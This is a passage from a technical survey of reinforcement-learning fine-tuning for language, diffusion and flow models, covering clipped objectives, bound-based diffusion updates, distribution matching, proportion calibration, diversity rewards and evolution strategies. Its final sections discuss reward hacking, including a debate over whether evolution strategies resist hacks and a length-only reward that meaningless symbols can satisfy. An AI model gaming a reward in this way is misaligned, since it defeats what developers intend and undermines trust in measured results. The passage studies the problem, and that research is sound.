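The error can also go in only one direction, because the minimum is never larger than ρA. If the baseline is fixed, the ratios are for whole outputs, and the average is over everything the old model could produce, then the clipped objective is never larger than the new model's expected reward minus the baseline. The two are equal before the first step, so any rise in the clipped objective from there guarantees at least as large a rise in the real expected reward, which a smoothed surrogate of the reward does not guarantee.

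In the threshold example, with no baseline and ε = 0.2, moving θ from −1 to −0.9 raises the clipped objective from 0.159 to 0.183, just below the true pass probability of 0.184. The clipped objective cannot exceed 1.2 × 0.159 = 0.190 however far θ moves, so the program has to draw new samples to make further progress.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because a batch contains a limited number of answers, and an update may make those answers more likely without helping on others. Language-model implementations also commonly compute a separate ratio for each token, which is a further approximation. But the real test scores new answers in the next batch, so an update that lowered the pass probability shows up in the training reward.

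### Diffusion models and the probability of a path

The score-function gradient requires log p(x). This can be computed directly for a language model that generates one token at a time, but not for a diffusion model, because many sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same image and the image's probability combines all of them. The same difficulty arises with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a *velocity*, the direction in which to move a noisy image at each moment. An exact calculation exists for both, but it takes too much computation to use in training, according to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

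One remedy is to use the probability of the whole denoising path. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), the method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, does this. At each step the network computes a mean μ from the current noisy image x_t, and the sampler adds normal noise with standard deviation σ_t. The log-probability of the step is then easy to write down:

log p(x_(t−1) | x_t) = −‖x_(t−1) − μ(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

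Adding these terms gives the log-probability of the path. The reward depends only on the final image, so its average over paths equals its average over images. The score-function gradient for paths is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward, for the sampler that produced the paths.

Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models in this way. Flow models normally add noise only at the start of sampling, which leaves no step probabilities to differentiate, so Flow-GRPO uses a noisy sampler. This sampler needs many steps, and the program has to store the intermediate images.

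The estimate is also noisier than it needs to be. For a good image, the update pulls the network's prediction toward x_(t−1), which still contains noise, rather than toward the finished image. Xue and colleagues proved that both targets are right on average but the noisy one has a higher variance. Let t = 0 be a finished image and t = 1 pure noise. By their formula, the extra variance per image value is 8.1 when the sampler steps from t = 0.5 to 0.45, and 48 when it steps from 0.5 to 0.49. If the image values were themselves standard normal, the variance with a finished image as the target would be 2. When they trained image models from scratch with each kind of target, the models with noisy targets learned in the right direction but took longer to reach a given quality.

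### A bound on the finished image

The other remedy discards the path and estimates the probability of the finished image x_0. The program mixes the image with fresh noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε. The network then predicts the velocity ε − x_0. Averaged over t and ε, the squared error of its prediction v gives a lower bound on the log-probability:

log p(x_0) ≥ constant − E[w(t) ‖v(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖²]

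This is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). The weight w(t) must be (1 − t)/t for the bound to hold, but Xue and colleagues found that simpler weights worked better in practice.

Apart from the weight, the squared error is the loss developers minimise when they first train the model. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), proposed by Xue and colleagues, multiplies this loss by each image's advantage, so training reduces the network's error on good images and increases it on bad ones. The images can come from any sampler, including a fast one that adds no noise while sampling, and training can reuse each image with several fresh draws of noise.

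Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, arrived at a similar update from another starting point, the goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. Their method, RAM, trains the network toward the target

v_ref + A·((ε − x_0) − v)

where v_ref is the original model's prediction and A is the image's advantage. With A = 0, the target is the original model's prediction. A positive advantage shifts it toward the direction that leads to the sampled image, and a negative one shifts it away. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, showed that RAM, AWM and DiffusionNFT, a method that contrasts good and bad samples, all share this structure. Each combines a reward-weighted regression with a pull toward a reference prediction.

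### The bias from using a bound

Using a bound reintroduces an approximation, this time of the model's probabilities. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) writes the bound as the true log-probability minus a gap that is never negative, so the bound's gradient is the gradient of the log-probability minus the gradient of the gap. In an ideally trained model the gap is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the update is correct. As fine-tuning changes the model, the gap can grow and the update can drift away from the true gradient.

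Bad samples cause the most trouble. Training is supposed to make them less likely, but it can also lower their bound by widening the gap. *SPG* (2025) illustrates the problem with a two-token answer, "AA", from a text diffusion model. Suppose the model fills the two positions in random order. If it fills the first position first, it chooses A there with probability 0.1. If it fills that position second, after seeing the other A, the probability is 0.9. Let the second position get its A with probability 0.5 either way. The probability of "AA" is the average over the two orders:

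(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.25

The bound averages the logarithms of the two products instead, which gives −1.90, while the true log-probability is −1.39. If "AA" is a wrong answer, training has to lower the bound, which is nine times as sensitive to the 0.1 as to the 0.9. Cutting the 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound by 1.15 but reduces the probability of "AA" only from 25% to 22.75%.

*SPG* therefore uses an upper bound for bad samples, which responds more to the larger probability. Jiang and colleagues object that the upper bound itself needs an approximation, and that a bound that is exact at the end of training can still give the wrong gradient before then. Their method, DiPOD, closes the gap again by adding a term to each update that raises the lower bound on the model's own samples. They report more stable training and higher rewards than earlier methods on text diffusion models and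 robot control.

Text diffusion models have another source of error. The bound measures how well the model restores tokens hidden at random, but during generation the model works from partly filled answers of a different kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a reason to distrust the resulting gradients, and *GDSD* (2026) warns that the bias can make training collapse. Developers still use the bound in text diffusion models such as *LLaDA2.1* (2026), which combines it with PPO-style clipping.

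RAM has a different bias. Its derivation leaves out a term that penalizes moving away from the original model along the denoising path, because estimating that term was too noisy or took too much compute for images. Training therefore ends at only an approximation of the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, though the two agree when the reward is weak compared with the penalty.

None of these errors changes a sample's score. Developers still watch the real reward, so a bad update shows up as a stalled or falling training curve. Overfitting to a surrogate can hide this. Jiang and colleagues observed such a problem in the training curve with an earlier bound-based method on school mathematics problems. The reward rose at first, but training later became unstable.

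### Speed and reward

Bergmeister and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with 2.5 billion parameters. GenEval uses vision models to check whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. The OCR reward measures how closely the text in the image matches the requested text. PickScore is a learned preference score, and the methods used only its value. The table shows the reward on new prompts, with the number of training steps in brackets. The last column shows the ImageReward preference score after training on OCR, to check general image quality.

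| Method | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward after OCR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.56 | 21.79 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 (over 5,000) | 0.92 (1,200) | 23.31 (over 3,000) | 0.95 |
| AWM | 0.83 (300) | 0.97 (200) | 23.39 (1,000) | −0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 (900) | 0.96 (100) | 23.29 (1,400) | −0.97 |
| RAM | 0.97 (270) | 0.97 (60) | 23.67 (300) | 0.44 |

RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best reward in about 50 times fewer steps on GenEval, 48 times fewer on OCR and 34 times fewer on PickScore, and each step took slightly less computation. On OCR, however, all three faster methods ended with lower general image quality than Flow-GRPO, because the OCR reward favors legible text at the expense of appearance and the faster methods optimized it further.

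The ranking also depends on the settings. Xue and colleagues reached 0.985 on GenEval with AWM in their own experiments, which used 72 prompts per step instead of 48. They matched Flow-GRPO on that benchmark with 16.5 times less computing time. On PickScore, they needed 28 GPU-hours where Flow-GRPO needed 956. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, built on RAM and trained 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Their images also varied more than those from RAM with only a KL-style penalty.

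The differences in reward are much smaller at an equal budget. Li and colleagues gave each method the same number of GPU-hours on FLUX.1, another image generator, which started with an ImageReward score of 0.455. Flow-GRPO raised the score to 1.533, AWM to 1.669, DiffusionNFT to 1.671, and their own method to 1.764. Their method generates 96 rough images per prompt at low numerical precision, picks the 12 best and 12 worst, regenerates those at full precision and trains on them.

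Choi and colleagues changed one component at a time to find out where the speed comes from. Their best combination raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO. The starting score is low because they turned off guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely; with guidance, the original model scores 0.63. They conclude that the bound matters most. But with a noisy sampler, the bound was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO, and the rest of the gain came from a sampler that needs 10 steps instead of 40. The bound makes that sampler usable, so its main benefit may be faster sampling rather than a better gradient.

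The exact form of the update mattered less. The simplest objective, which used neither clipping nor division by the standard deviation, scored 0.96 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 for GRPO with both.

### SEPO and ratios between sequences

Some text diffusion models output ratios of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Given a sequence x, the network estimates how likely each of several other sequences y is relative to x, s_y = p(y)/p(x). In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) derived a score-function gradient for these models. They call the method Score Entropy Policy Optimisation (SEPO).

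The ratios determine the probability of x, because all probabilities add up to 1. If three sequences have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratios relative to the first are 0.6 and 0.4, and 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.4) gives back 0.5. In general, with sums over every sequence y other than x:

log p(x) = −log(1 + Σ s_y)

∇log p(x) = −Σ p(y) ∇log s_y

Multiplying the second line by the reward and averaging over samples gives the gradient of the expected reward without relaxing the tokens. In practice the gradient is approximate, because the network supplies ratios only for sequences that differ from x in one token, and the weights p(y) have to come from the sampler's step probabilities. SEPO then adds PPO's ratio clipping and either a critic or GRPO's group advantages.

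Zekri and Boullé fine-tuned a text diffusion model with 320 million parameters using scores from a learned reward model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as the judge on 153 prompts, chose the fine-tuned model's answers over the original's in 64% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the version and the number of denoising steps. The fine-tuned model's answers were more coherent, but some still read like a continuation of the prompt instead of a reply. Their experiment with a non-differentiable reward, which scored DNA sequences on their content of the bases C and G, mainly illustrated a convergence theorem. The DiPOD experiments give stronger evidence from text diffusion, on tasks with checkable answers. DiPOD improved results on mathematics and number puzzles, and was the first method to saturate the Sudoku benchmark without worked examples in the prompt.

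## The case for choosing a target distribution and training toward it

An indicator reward for passing a test suite gives the same score to a model that always prints the same working program and a model that writes a thousand different working programs. For some uses this does not matter, but a story generator that produces only one story is of little value. *Mode collapse* is the loss of variety that occurs when a model concentrates on a few outputs. *Distribution matching* guards against it by specifying how often each output should appear and then training the model toward those frequencies.

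Ordinary gradient ascent can move a model toward collapse even when the gradient is exact. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Two pass, with probabilities of 8% and 2%, and the third fails. The model's probabilities are a softmax of one score per answer. Gradient ascent raises the score of a passing answer at the rate p(1 − J), where p is that answer's probability and J is the total pass probability, so the more common answer gains faster. By the time J reaches 90%, the two passing answers have probabilities of about 87% and 3%. Their ratio has grown from 4 to about 27, even though both earn the same reward.

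In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave a reward of 1 to texts that met a condition, such as containing the word "amazing" or being rated positive by a sentiment classifier. Models trained with REINFORCE quickly learned to meet the conditions, but their texts became more repetitive and more like one another.

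### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages collapse because it makes any departure from the original model costly. Write p_ref for the original output distribution. The task is to find the distribution p that maximises

E_p[R(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Define a new distribution

p*(x) = p_ref(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x) = β log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in p_ref and leaves

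β log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*)

Only the second term depends on p, so the best choice is p = p*, where the divergence is zero. Korbak and colleagues prove this, and also prove that a network that cannot represent p* exactly does best by minimising KL(p ‖ p*). KL-penalised training is therefore a form of distribution matching, even if the developer never writes down the target.

The distribution p* is an *exponential tilt* of the original. With an indicator reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by another, so passing outputs keep their relative probabilities. The odds of passing grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

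If 10% of the original model's outputs pass and β = 0.5, the original odds of passing are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by e² = 7.39 gives odds of 0.821, which corresponds to a pass rate of 45%. In the example with three answers, the passing answers go from 8% and 2% to 36% and 9%, so their ratio is still 4.

A smaller β gives a higher pass rate. With β = 0.1, the target passes 99.96% of the time. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the original model restricted to outputs that pass. The KL divergence of this restricted model from the original is −log(0.1), or 2.3. The divergence is 13.8 for a collapsed model that always gives the same passing output, if that output had a probability of one in a million under the original. Both models always pass, so the restricted model scores higher on the penalised objective for any positive β.

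A real network may not be able to match the target. In the earlier threshold example with β = 0.2, the best shifted bell curve passes 74% of the time. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e⁵ = 148 and passes 97% of the time, but its density jumps at the threshold, which no shifted bell curve can reproduce.

### The Bayesian reading and an objection to it

The tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, e^(R/β) measures how well each output fits the evidence, and p* is the posterior. The match is clearest as β approaches zero, when p* becomes the original model's distribution conditioned on the output passing.

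This view separates the choice of a target from the method used to approximate it. Bad outputs can come from a poorly chosen target, even if training matches it perfectly, or from training that fails to match a good target. Rejection sampling helps to tell these problems apart because it draws from the target without any training, so a developer can inspect the target before fine-tuning. The program samples from the original model, keeps every output that passes, and keeps each failing output with probability e^(−1/β), which is 13.5% for β = 0.5. In the 10% example, it keeps about 22% of the samples, and 45% of those pass.

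Critics of this reading reply that a developer should state what they value and optimise that. If the task is to find a proof, they see no merit in choosing at random among several valid ones. If the developer wants ten different answers, the reward should include a term for variety, because staying close to web text is an indirect way to get it. These critics see the KL penalty as a practical device that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that a learned reward can keep up.

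Defenders answer that nobody can write down everything they value. The original model learned from human writing, so its probabilities contain information about fluency and good sense that a short reward leaves out. If the goal is to model what people would plausibly write, the original distribution is also part of the goal.

The dispute depends largely on how complete the reward is. A proof checker measures nearly everything that matters about a proof, so little is lost if the model always gives the same valid one, but a test for whether an image contains two dogs measures very little of what makes a good image. The critics' advice to state the extra goals explicitly is still useful there, and can be followed by requiring a certain proportion or rewarding variety.

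### Ways to train toward the target

The divergence KL(p ‖ p*) is an average over the trained model's own outputs. Korbak and colleagues instead minimise KL(p* ‖ p), which averages over outputs from the target. Sampling from the target is usually expensive, so they sample from the model and correct with weights. In its simplest form, the update multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by

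p*(x)/p(x) − 1

This weight depends on how often the model already produces the output. In the example with three answers, suppose the target is the original model restricted to passing answers, which gives the two passing answers probabilities of 80% and 20%. If ordinary training has changed the model's probabilities for them to 87% and 3%, the weights are about −0.08 for the common answer and more than 5 for the rare one, so the update makes the common answer less likely even though it passes.

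On GPT-2, this method stayed closer to the original model than REINFORCE did and kept more variety. KL-penalised training with the score-function gradient also lost variety in these experiments and was very unstable. The theoretical optimum preserves the mix of passing outputs, but a training run may not reach it.

The score-function gradient is still noisy with these weights. The word "amazing" appeared in about one in 10,000 of the original model's texts. Without the −1, which acts as a baseline, training with batches of 256 texts never raised that rate to 50%. Adding the baseline allowed training to reach 50% after a million samples.

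*Reward-weighted regression* replaces the policy gradient with the loss that developers use in ordinary training. If samples from p* were available, training a new model to give them high probability would bring it toward p*. Samples from the old model serve the same purpose if each one has the weight e^(R/β)/Z. Since Z is unknown, the program estimates it from a group of outputs for the same prompt:

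weight of output i = e^(R_i/β) / (mean of e^(R_j/β) over the group)

With eight answers, two of them correct, and β = 0.5, each correct answer gets a weight of 2.85 and each wrong one 0.38. Correct answers make up 25% of the sample but 71% of the total weight, which is exactly the share the tilt would give them at a 25% base rate.

If each round draws its samples from the latest model, the tilts compound. With β = 0.5, exact rounds would raise a 10% pass rate to 45%, then 86%, then 98%. Each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous model, so limiting the total change requires a separate pull toward the original model, such as the one in RAM.

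Image generators need a further approximation because many finished images could have led to the same noisy image. Computing the exact weight means comparing each finished image with the average over all of these, but the program compares it with the group of images for the prompt instead. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proves that, for flow models, this changes the length of the average update but not its direction. Estimating the exact average would be worse in practice. Usually the only sampled image compatible with a noisy image is the one that produced it, so every weight would become 1 and the update would vanish.

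The choice of divergence also changes the weights. If the penalty is β times half the average of (p/p_ref − 1)², known as a chi-squared penalty, the weight becomes linear in the reward:

1 + (R(x) − average reward)/β

With a 10% pass rate and β = 0.5, the formula gives weights of 2.8 for passes and 0.8 for failures, which raises the pass rate to 28%. But with β = 0.05, it gives failures a weight of −1, which would make their probability negative. The correct solution sets such weights to zero and rescales the rest.

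Li, Zhao and Zhao show that DiffusionNFT uses the linear weight without this cutoff. In their run with linear weights, the formula broke the limit on 86.8% of training steps, and training later collapsed. Restoring the cutoff prevented the collapse and raised rewards.

Simple distributions make it possible to compare a trained model with the exact target. Cuin, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used points in a plane and rewarded those in the lower half. Their models assign each point an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)), so the exact tilt subtracts 1/β from the energy of every rewarded point. If half the original points were in the lower half, the target with β = 0.25 would put 98.2% of points there.

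Cuin and colleagues compared two ways of training these models, both of which update a set of sample points along with the model. The points can lag behind as the model changes, and in the older method their average reward could differ considerably from that of fresh samples. Reweighting the points to match the current model corrected most of this error and gave a better balance of reward and KL penalty when β was small.

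### Training a model to produce chosen proportions

Some goals are about the proportion of a model's outputs that have a certain feature. For example, a developer may want half of a model's stories about lawyers to have a female lawyer. No single story can meet or fail this goal, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it cannot be expressed as maximising a reward for individual texts.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, treat the goal as a constraint on an average. Let h(x) be some measurement of an output and h* its desired average. Their approach, CGM, looks for the model closest to the original in KL divergence that satisfies

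E[h(x)] = h*

If h is 1 for outputs in some class and 0 for the rest, E[h] is the share of outputs in that class. Among all distributions, the solution is again an exponential tilt, p_ref(x) e^(αh(x)) / Z, with α chosen to meet the constraint. For a class with original share q, the required value is

α = log[ h*(1 − q) / ((1 − h*)q) ]

Raising a class from 10% to 50% of outputs changes its odds from 1/9 to 1, so α = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A reward of 1 for membership, with a KL coefficient of β = 1/α ≈ 0.45, has the same optimum. A KL-penalised reward for individual outputs can therefore produce a chosen share, but the reward must be scaled to the class's starting share, since the same α would raise a 1% class to only 8.3%.

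CGM-relax replaces the exact constraint with a penalty for missing it, and minimises

‖E[h(x)] − h*‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The number λ controls the compromise. In the 10% example, an ideal model would end at a share of 41% with λ = 0.1 and 49% with λ = 0.01.

For a single measurement, the gradient of the squared error is

2(E[h(x)] − h*) · E[h(x) ∇log p(x)]

Like a reward in the score-function gradient, h does not have to be differentiable, so it can be the output of a classifier or any other program. The factor in front changes sign when the average passes h*. Training therefore raises the share when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, whereas an unpenalised reward for membership would keep raising the share.

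Squaring the error of a batch average introduces a bias. Even when the true share matches the target, the share in a small batch is usually a little off, so its squared error is positive. On average, this adds the variance of h divided by the batch size M. With a target of 80% and batches of ten, the expected uncorrected penalty is lowest at a share of 83%, because the variance shrinks as the share approaches 100%. Smith and colleagues estimate the variance from the same batch and subtract that estimate divided by M, which makes the penalty estimate correct on average.

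CGM-reward instead draws N outputs from the original model, uses them to estimate α, and then runs KL-penalised training with the reward αh(x). This avoids a search for a good λ, but the estimate of α can fail. With a single class, α has no finite estimate if none of the N samples belongs to that class. With many measurements, it may be impossible to reweight the samples so that every average matches its target.

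Smith and colleagues tested both methods on a small diffusion model for which they could calculate the target distribution exactly. The model's outputs formed two separate clusters of equal size, and the goal was to raise one cluster's share to 80%. Both methods came close to the target distribution with suitable settings.

They then tried to halve the share of increasingly rare clusters, using 100 samples per batch. Both methods removed 80–90% of the error for a cluster that started at 1%, and about half for one that started at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a batch contains at most 0.1 examples of the cluster on average. Performance worsened for still rarer clusters. Raising a cluster from 0.1% to 80% worked well, perhaps because the cluster supplies more examples as its share rises.

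The methods differed more clearly when the number of constraints varied. Smith and colleagues gave the model independent coordinates, each with two clusters, and constrained one cluster in each coordinate to an 80% share. With batches of 10,000, CGM-relax removed most of the error for up to 1,000 constraints, though it moved further from the original model than necessary. CGM-reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints, but with more than 30 it usually could not estimate α. CGM-relax performed better even when the researchers gave CGM-reward the exact α.

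### Results on proteins, images and stories

The protein experiments used Genie2, a 15-million-parameter diffusion model, and ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that fills in hidden parts of a protein structure. Both produced too few proteins rich in beta strands, which are extended stretches of the protein chain. Smith and colleagues defined up to 99 yes-or-no measurements, each recording whether a protein's fractions of strands and helices were below a pair of cutoffs. They took the target averages from a database of natural proteins.

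CGM-relax brought Genie2's mix of structures nearly five times closer to that of natural proteins, and ESM3-open's about twice as close, as measured by a symmetrical form of KL divergence. More of the designs failed a check of physical plausibility, but the increase was much smaller than from simply adding more randomness during sampling. For Genie2, 14% of designs failed after CGM, compared with 74% with more sampling noise. With 2,500 samples, CGM-reward could handle only 15 of the 99 measurements. It brought Genie2 twice as close to natural proteins and ESM3-open 1.6 times as close, and its Genie2 designs failed less often than those from CGM-relax.

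The image experiment used TarFlow, a 463-million-parameter model that generates animal faces. About 36% of its wildlife images were lions, and fewer than 7% were foxes or wolves. The goal was to generate six animals in equal shares, with a language model identifying the animal in each image. CGM-relax reduced the total variation distance from equal shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) from 0.306 to 0.101. The images also became somewhat less realistic by a standard statistical measure. About 8% showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward changed the model little and did not correct the shares.

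Smith and colleagues used the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT to write children's stories about characters in various professions. Only 18% of the lawyers in its stories were women, compared with 41% of American lawyers in 2024. They scored each story −1 for a male character, 0 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a female one, and aimed for an average of 0 for each profession. Asking for gender balance in the prompt helped but left a substantial gap.

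CGM-relax removed up to 94% of the imbalance, compared with about 81% for an earlier distribution-matching method. CGM-relax moved further from the original model, but sample stories showed no loss of quality. CGM-reward did slightly better than the earlier method at the same distance from the original model. Of six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two less so.

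These experiments support using CGM-relax to correct known proportions, including many at once. But a model can satisfy the constraints and still produce poor outputs, as the blended animals show, because h measures only what the developer thought to include. CGM also requires a model whose probabilities are practical to compute.

### Rewarding variety directly

Variety is harder to express as a fixed proportion, because whether an image adds variety depends on the other images the model generates. Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), an October 2026 method from Passaro and colleagues, turns such a goal into a reward for each sample.

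Suppose the developer wants to reduce the chance that two independent outputs are identical, which is Σp(x)². Adding a small probability δ to output x raises this sum by about 2p(x)δ. The rate of change, 2p(x), is the *first variation* of the sum. Its negative can serve as a reward, so that outputs the model already produces often get a lower reward. In the example with three answers, ordinary training raised the common answer to 87% and left the rare one at 3%, so this reward is −1.74 for the common answer and −0.06 for the rare one.

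The same step works for any sufficiently smooth penalty on the distribution. DFR adds the resulting reward to the task reward, and the score-function gradient of the combined reward is the gradient of the whole objective. With a KL penalty, the optimum is still an exponential tilt of the original model, but the reward in the exponent now depends on the distribution, so DFR recalculates this reward as the model changes. It generates a group of images for a prompt, compares each image with the others without differentiating the comparison, and adds the result to that image's advantage.

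Passaro and colleagues tested three penalties:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rewards an image for being far from the model's other images and close to images from the original model. It compares latents and needs no separate network.
- Fréchet distance (FD) rewards images that bring the mean and spread of certain image features back toward those of the original model.
- DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, supplies a reward for looking different from the model's other images. This version does not pull toward the original model.

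They added each one to RAM. RAM already penalises changes to the network's predictions, but this limits changes in the finished images only indirectly, because it also penalises reaching the same images by a different route.

The table compares models when they first reached a reward of 0.96 on GenEval or on the OCR task. Drift measures the distance from the original model's images, so lower is better. Higher diversity is better. The RAM row uses the strongest setting of RAM's own penalty that still reached 0.96.

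| Method | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | OCR drift | OCR diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| RAM with MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| RAM with FD | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| RAM with DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

The DreamSim version raised diversity by 29% on GenEval and 17% on OCR. The versions that pull toward the original model reduced drift more on both tasks. Strengthening RAM's own penalty could not achieve the same result, because the reward stayed below 0.96 at stronger settings.

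Even the most diverse model was still much less diverse than the original, recovering about 40% of the diversity that RAM had lost on GenEval and about half on OCR. Full recovery may not be the right standard, because the original model's diversity figure includes images that fail the task, and a set of correct images may vary less.

The extra rewards added 3–9% to the time per training step. On OCR, the MMD version also took about a third longer than RAM with the same penalty setting to reach the target reward. Pulling the model toward the original preserves the original's biases as well as its variety, so a developer who wants different proportions would still have to specify them.

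## The case for averaging the reward over perturbed models

*Evolution strategies* (ES) train a model without differentiating anything. The training program makes slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy with the real reward, and moves the model's parameters toward the copies that scored well. ES therefore explores by sampling different models, rather than different outputs from one model as a policy gradient does.

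The method dates from the 1970s. Until recently, researchers used it on neural networks with at most a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more copies per update, and most assumed it could not work for models with billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to every parameter of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 copies.

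### One update, step by step

Let θ be the model's parameters. The program draws N lists of random numbers, ε_1 to ε_N, each with one standard normal number for every parameter. Copy i of the model has parameters θ + σε_i, where σ is the *noise scale*. With σ = 0.001, a typical parameter changes by about 0.001.

Each copy then answers the training prompts, and its average score is R_i. The program subtracts the mean score of the group and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a weight Z_i. It then updates the model:

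θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose four copies pass 60%, 50%, 40% and 50% of the prompts. Their weights in the update are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, so it moves θ toward the first copy and away from the third.

If every perturbed copy of the model gets the same score, the update has no direction. This happens more easily with pass-or-fail rewards. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han note that evolutionary strategies can work with a population size of N = 1 when the reward is a smooth measure of prediction error, while pass-or-fail training often needs about 30. They attribute most of this difference to how the reward is designed and normalised.

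ES needs little more memory than running the model does. It stores nothing for a backward pass, and it keeps the random seed for each perturbed copy instead of the noise itself, which it regenerates one layer at a time.

### What the averaging smooths

Write R(θ) for the average score of a model with parameters θ. ES maximises

E[R(θ + σε)]

where the average is over the random perturbation ε. The gradient is

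E[R(θ + σε) ε] / σ

This is the score-function gradient again, with a bell curve over parameters in place of the output distribution.

Qiu and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, in which each copy chooses its most probable token at every step, so a copy always gives the same answer to a prompt. A small enough change to θ usually leaves every answer unchanged, so R(θ) is flat with occasional jumps, and all the smoothing comes from the perturbations.

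With greedy decoding, the one-parameter model that chooses between "7" (correct) and "8" answers "7" whenever θ is above zero. At θ = −1 it always fails, and small changes to θ do not help. But when we add noise with σ = 1 to θ, 15.9% of the perturbed copies have a positive parameter and pass. The slope of the average reward with respect to θ is 0.242. These numbers match the threshold example because adding noise to the parameter here has the same effect as adding noise to the output there.

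ES still scores each copy 0 or 1 on the original test, unlike a method that smooths the reward itself. But the average measures how well the perturbed copies perform, and developers normally deploy the unperturbed model at the centre. At θ = 0.5, the central model is always right, although only 69% of its copies are. The average can also rise while the central model gets worse, if enough of the copies improve.

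### Why a group of models might be harder to hack

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone to reward hacking because it optimises a "solution distribution", while reinforcement learning optimises a single solution. They say a hacked model usually has few high-scoring models near it.

Suppose that along one direction in parameter space, hacked models score 1 within a range 0.2σ wide, honest models score 0.6 within a separate range 4σ wide, and all other models score zero. The perturbed copies score 0.08 on average when centred on the hack and 0.57 when centred on the honest range. The ES objective is therefore higher for the honest models, even though the hack has the higher peak score.

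Qiu and colleagues' contrast between optimising a "solution distribution" and reinforcement learning holds only if a "solution" means a complete set of parameters, because ordinary policy gradients also optimise a distribution, over the outputs of one model. Averaging the reward over outputs does not discourage a hack, since a model can earn the maximum by always producing the hacked output. Averaging over parameters does, but only if small perturbations stop the hack from working. The argument therefore depends on hacks being more fragile than honest solutions, since an equally fragile honest solution would suffer the same penalty.

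A forum post, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, drew attention to the possible benefit for safety, and the discussion below it turned on this premise. One commenter expected no difference in hacking, because ES and policy gradients both estimate the gradient of expected reward. That is true in the limit of small σ if the copies sample their answers in the ordinary way. It is not true with greedy decoding, where the unsmoothed reward has no useful gradient. For a smooth reward and a modest σ, the ES objective is approximately

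R(θ) + (σ²/2) Σ ∂²R/∂θ_i²

The second term is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharp one. Participants in the discussion accepted that this could favour broad regions of high reward, but it was still unclear whether hacks are sharp peaks. "Reward hacking" is a human category, and one commenter saw no reason why it should correspond to sensitivity to parameter changes.

Another commenter raised a problem with relying on hacks being rare. If one copy in 1,000 finds a hack worth 100 while the others score 1, standardisation gives the hacked copy a weight of 31.6 and each of the others −0.03, so the update moves toward the hack. With 30 copies per update, a hack that affects one perturbation in 1,000 would appear in only about 3% of updates. When it did appear among 29 equal scores, its weight would be 5.4, which would move the central model about 9% of the way toward the hacked copy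 at the settings Qiu and colleagues used. Whether hacking then spreads depends on how much more common it is at the new position.

A direct test, suggested in the thread, is to perturb a hacked model by increasing amounts and measure how quickly its reward falls. Comparing the result with that of an honest model would show whether the premise is true for that task. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that noise in the parameters smooths a jagged reward landscape better than noise in the tokens, but they say this still needs direct evidence.

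### The conciseness experiment

The evidence on hacking comes from an experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. For each question, the researchers wrote down the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward was

R = −|length of response − length of shortest answer|

with length counted in characters. It does not check whether the response is correct, so three meaningless symbols earn as much as "Red".

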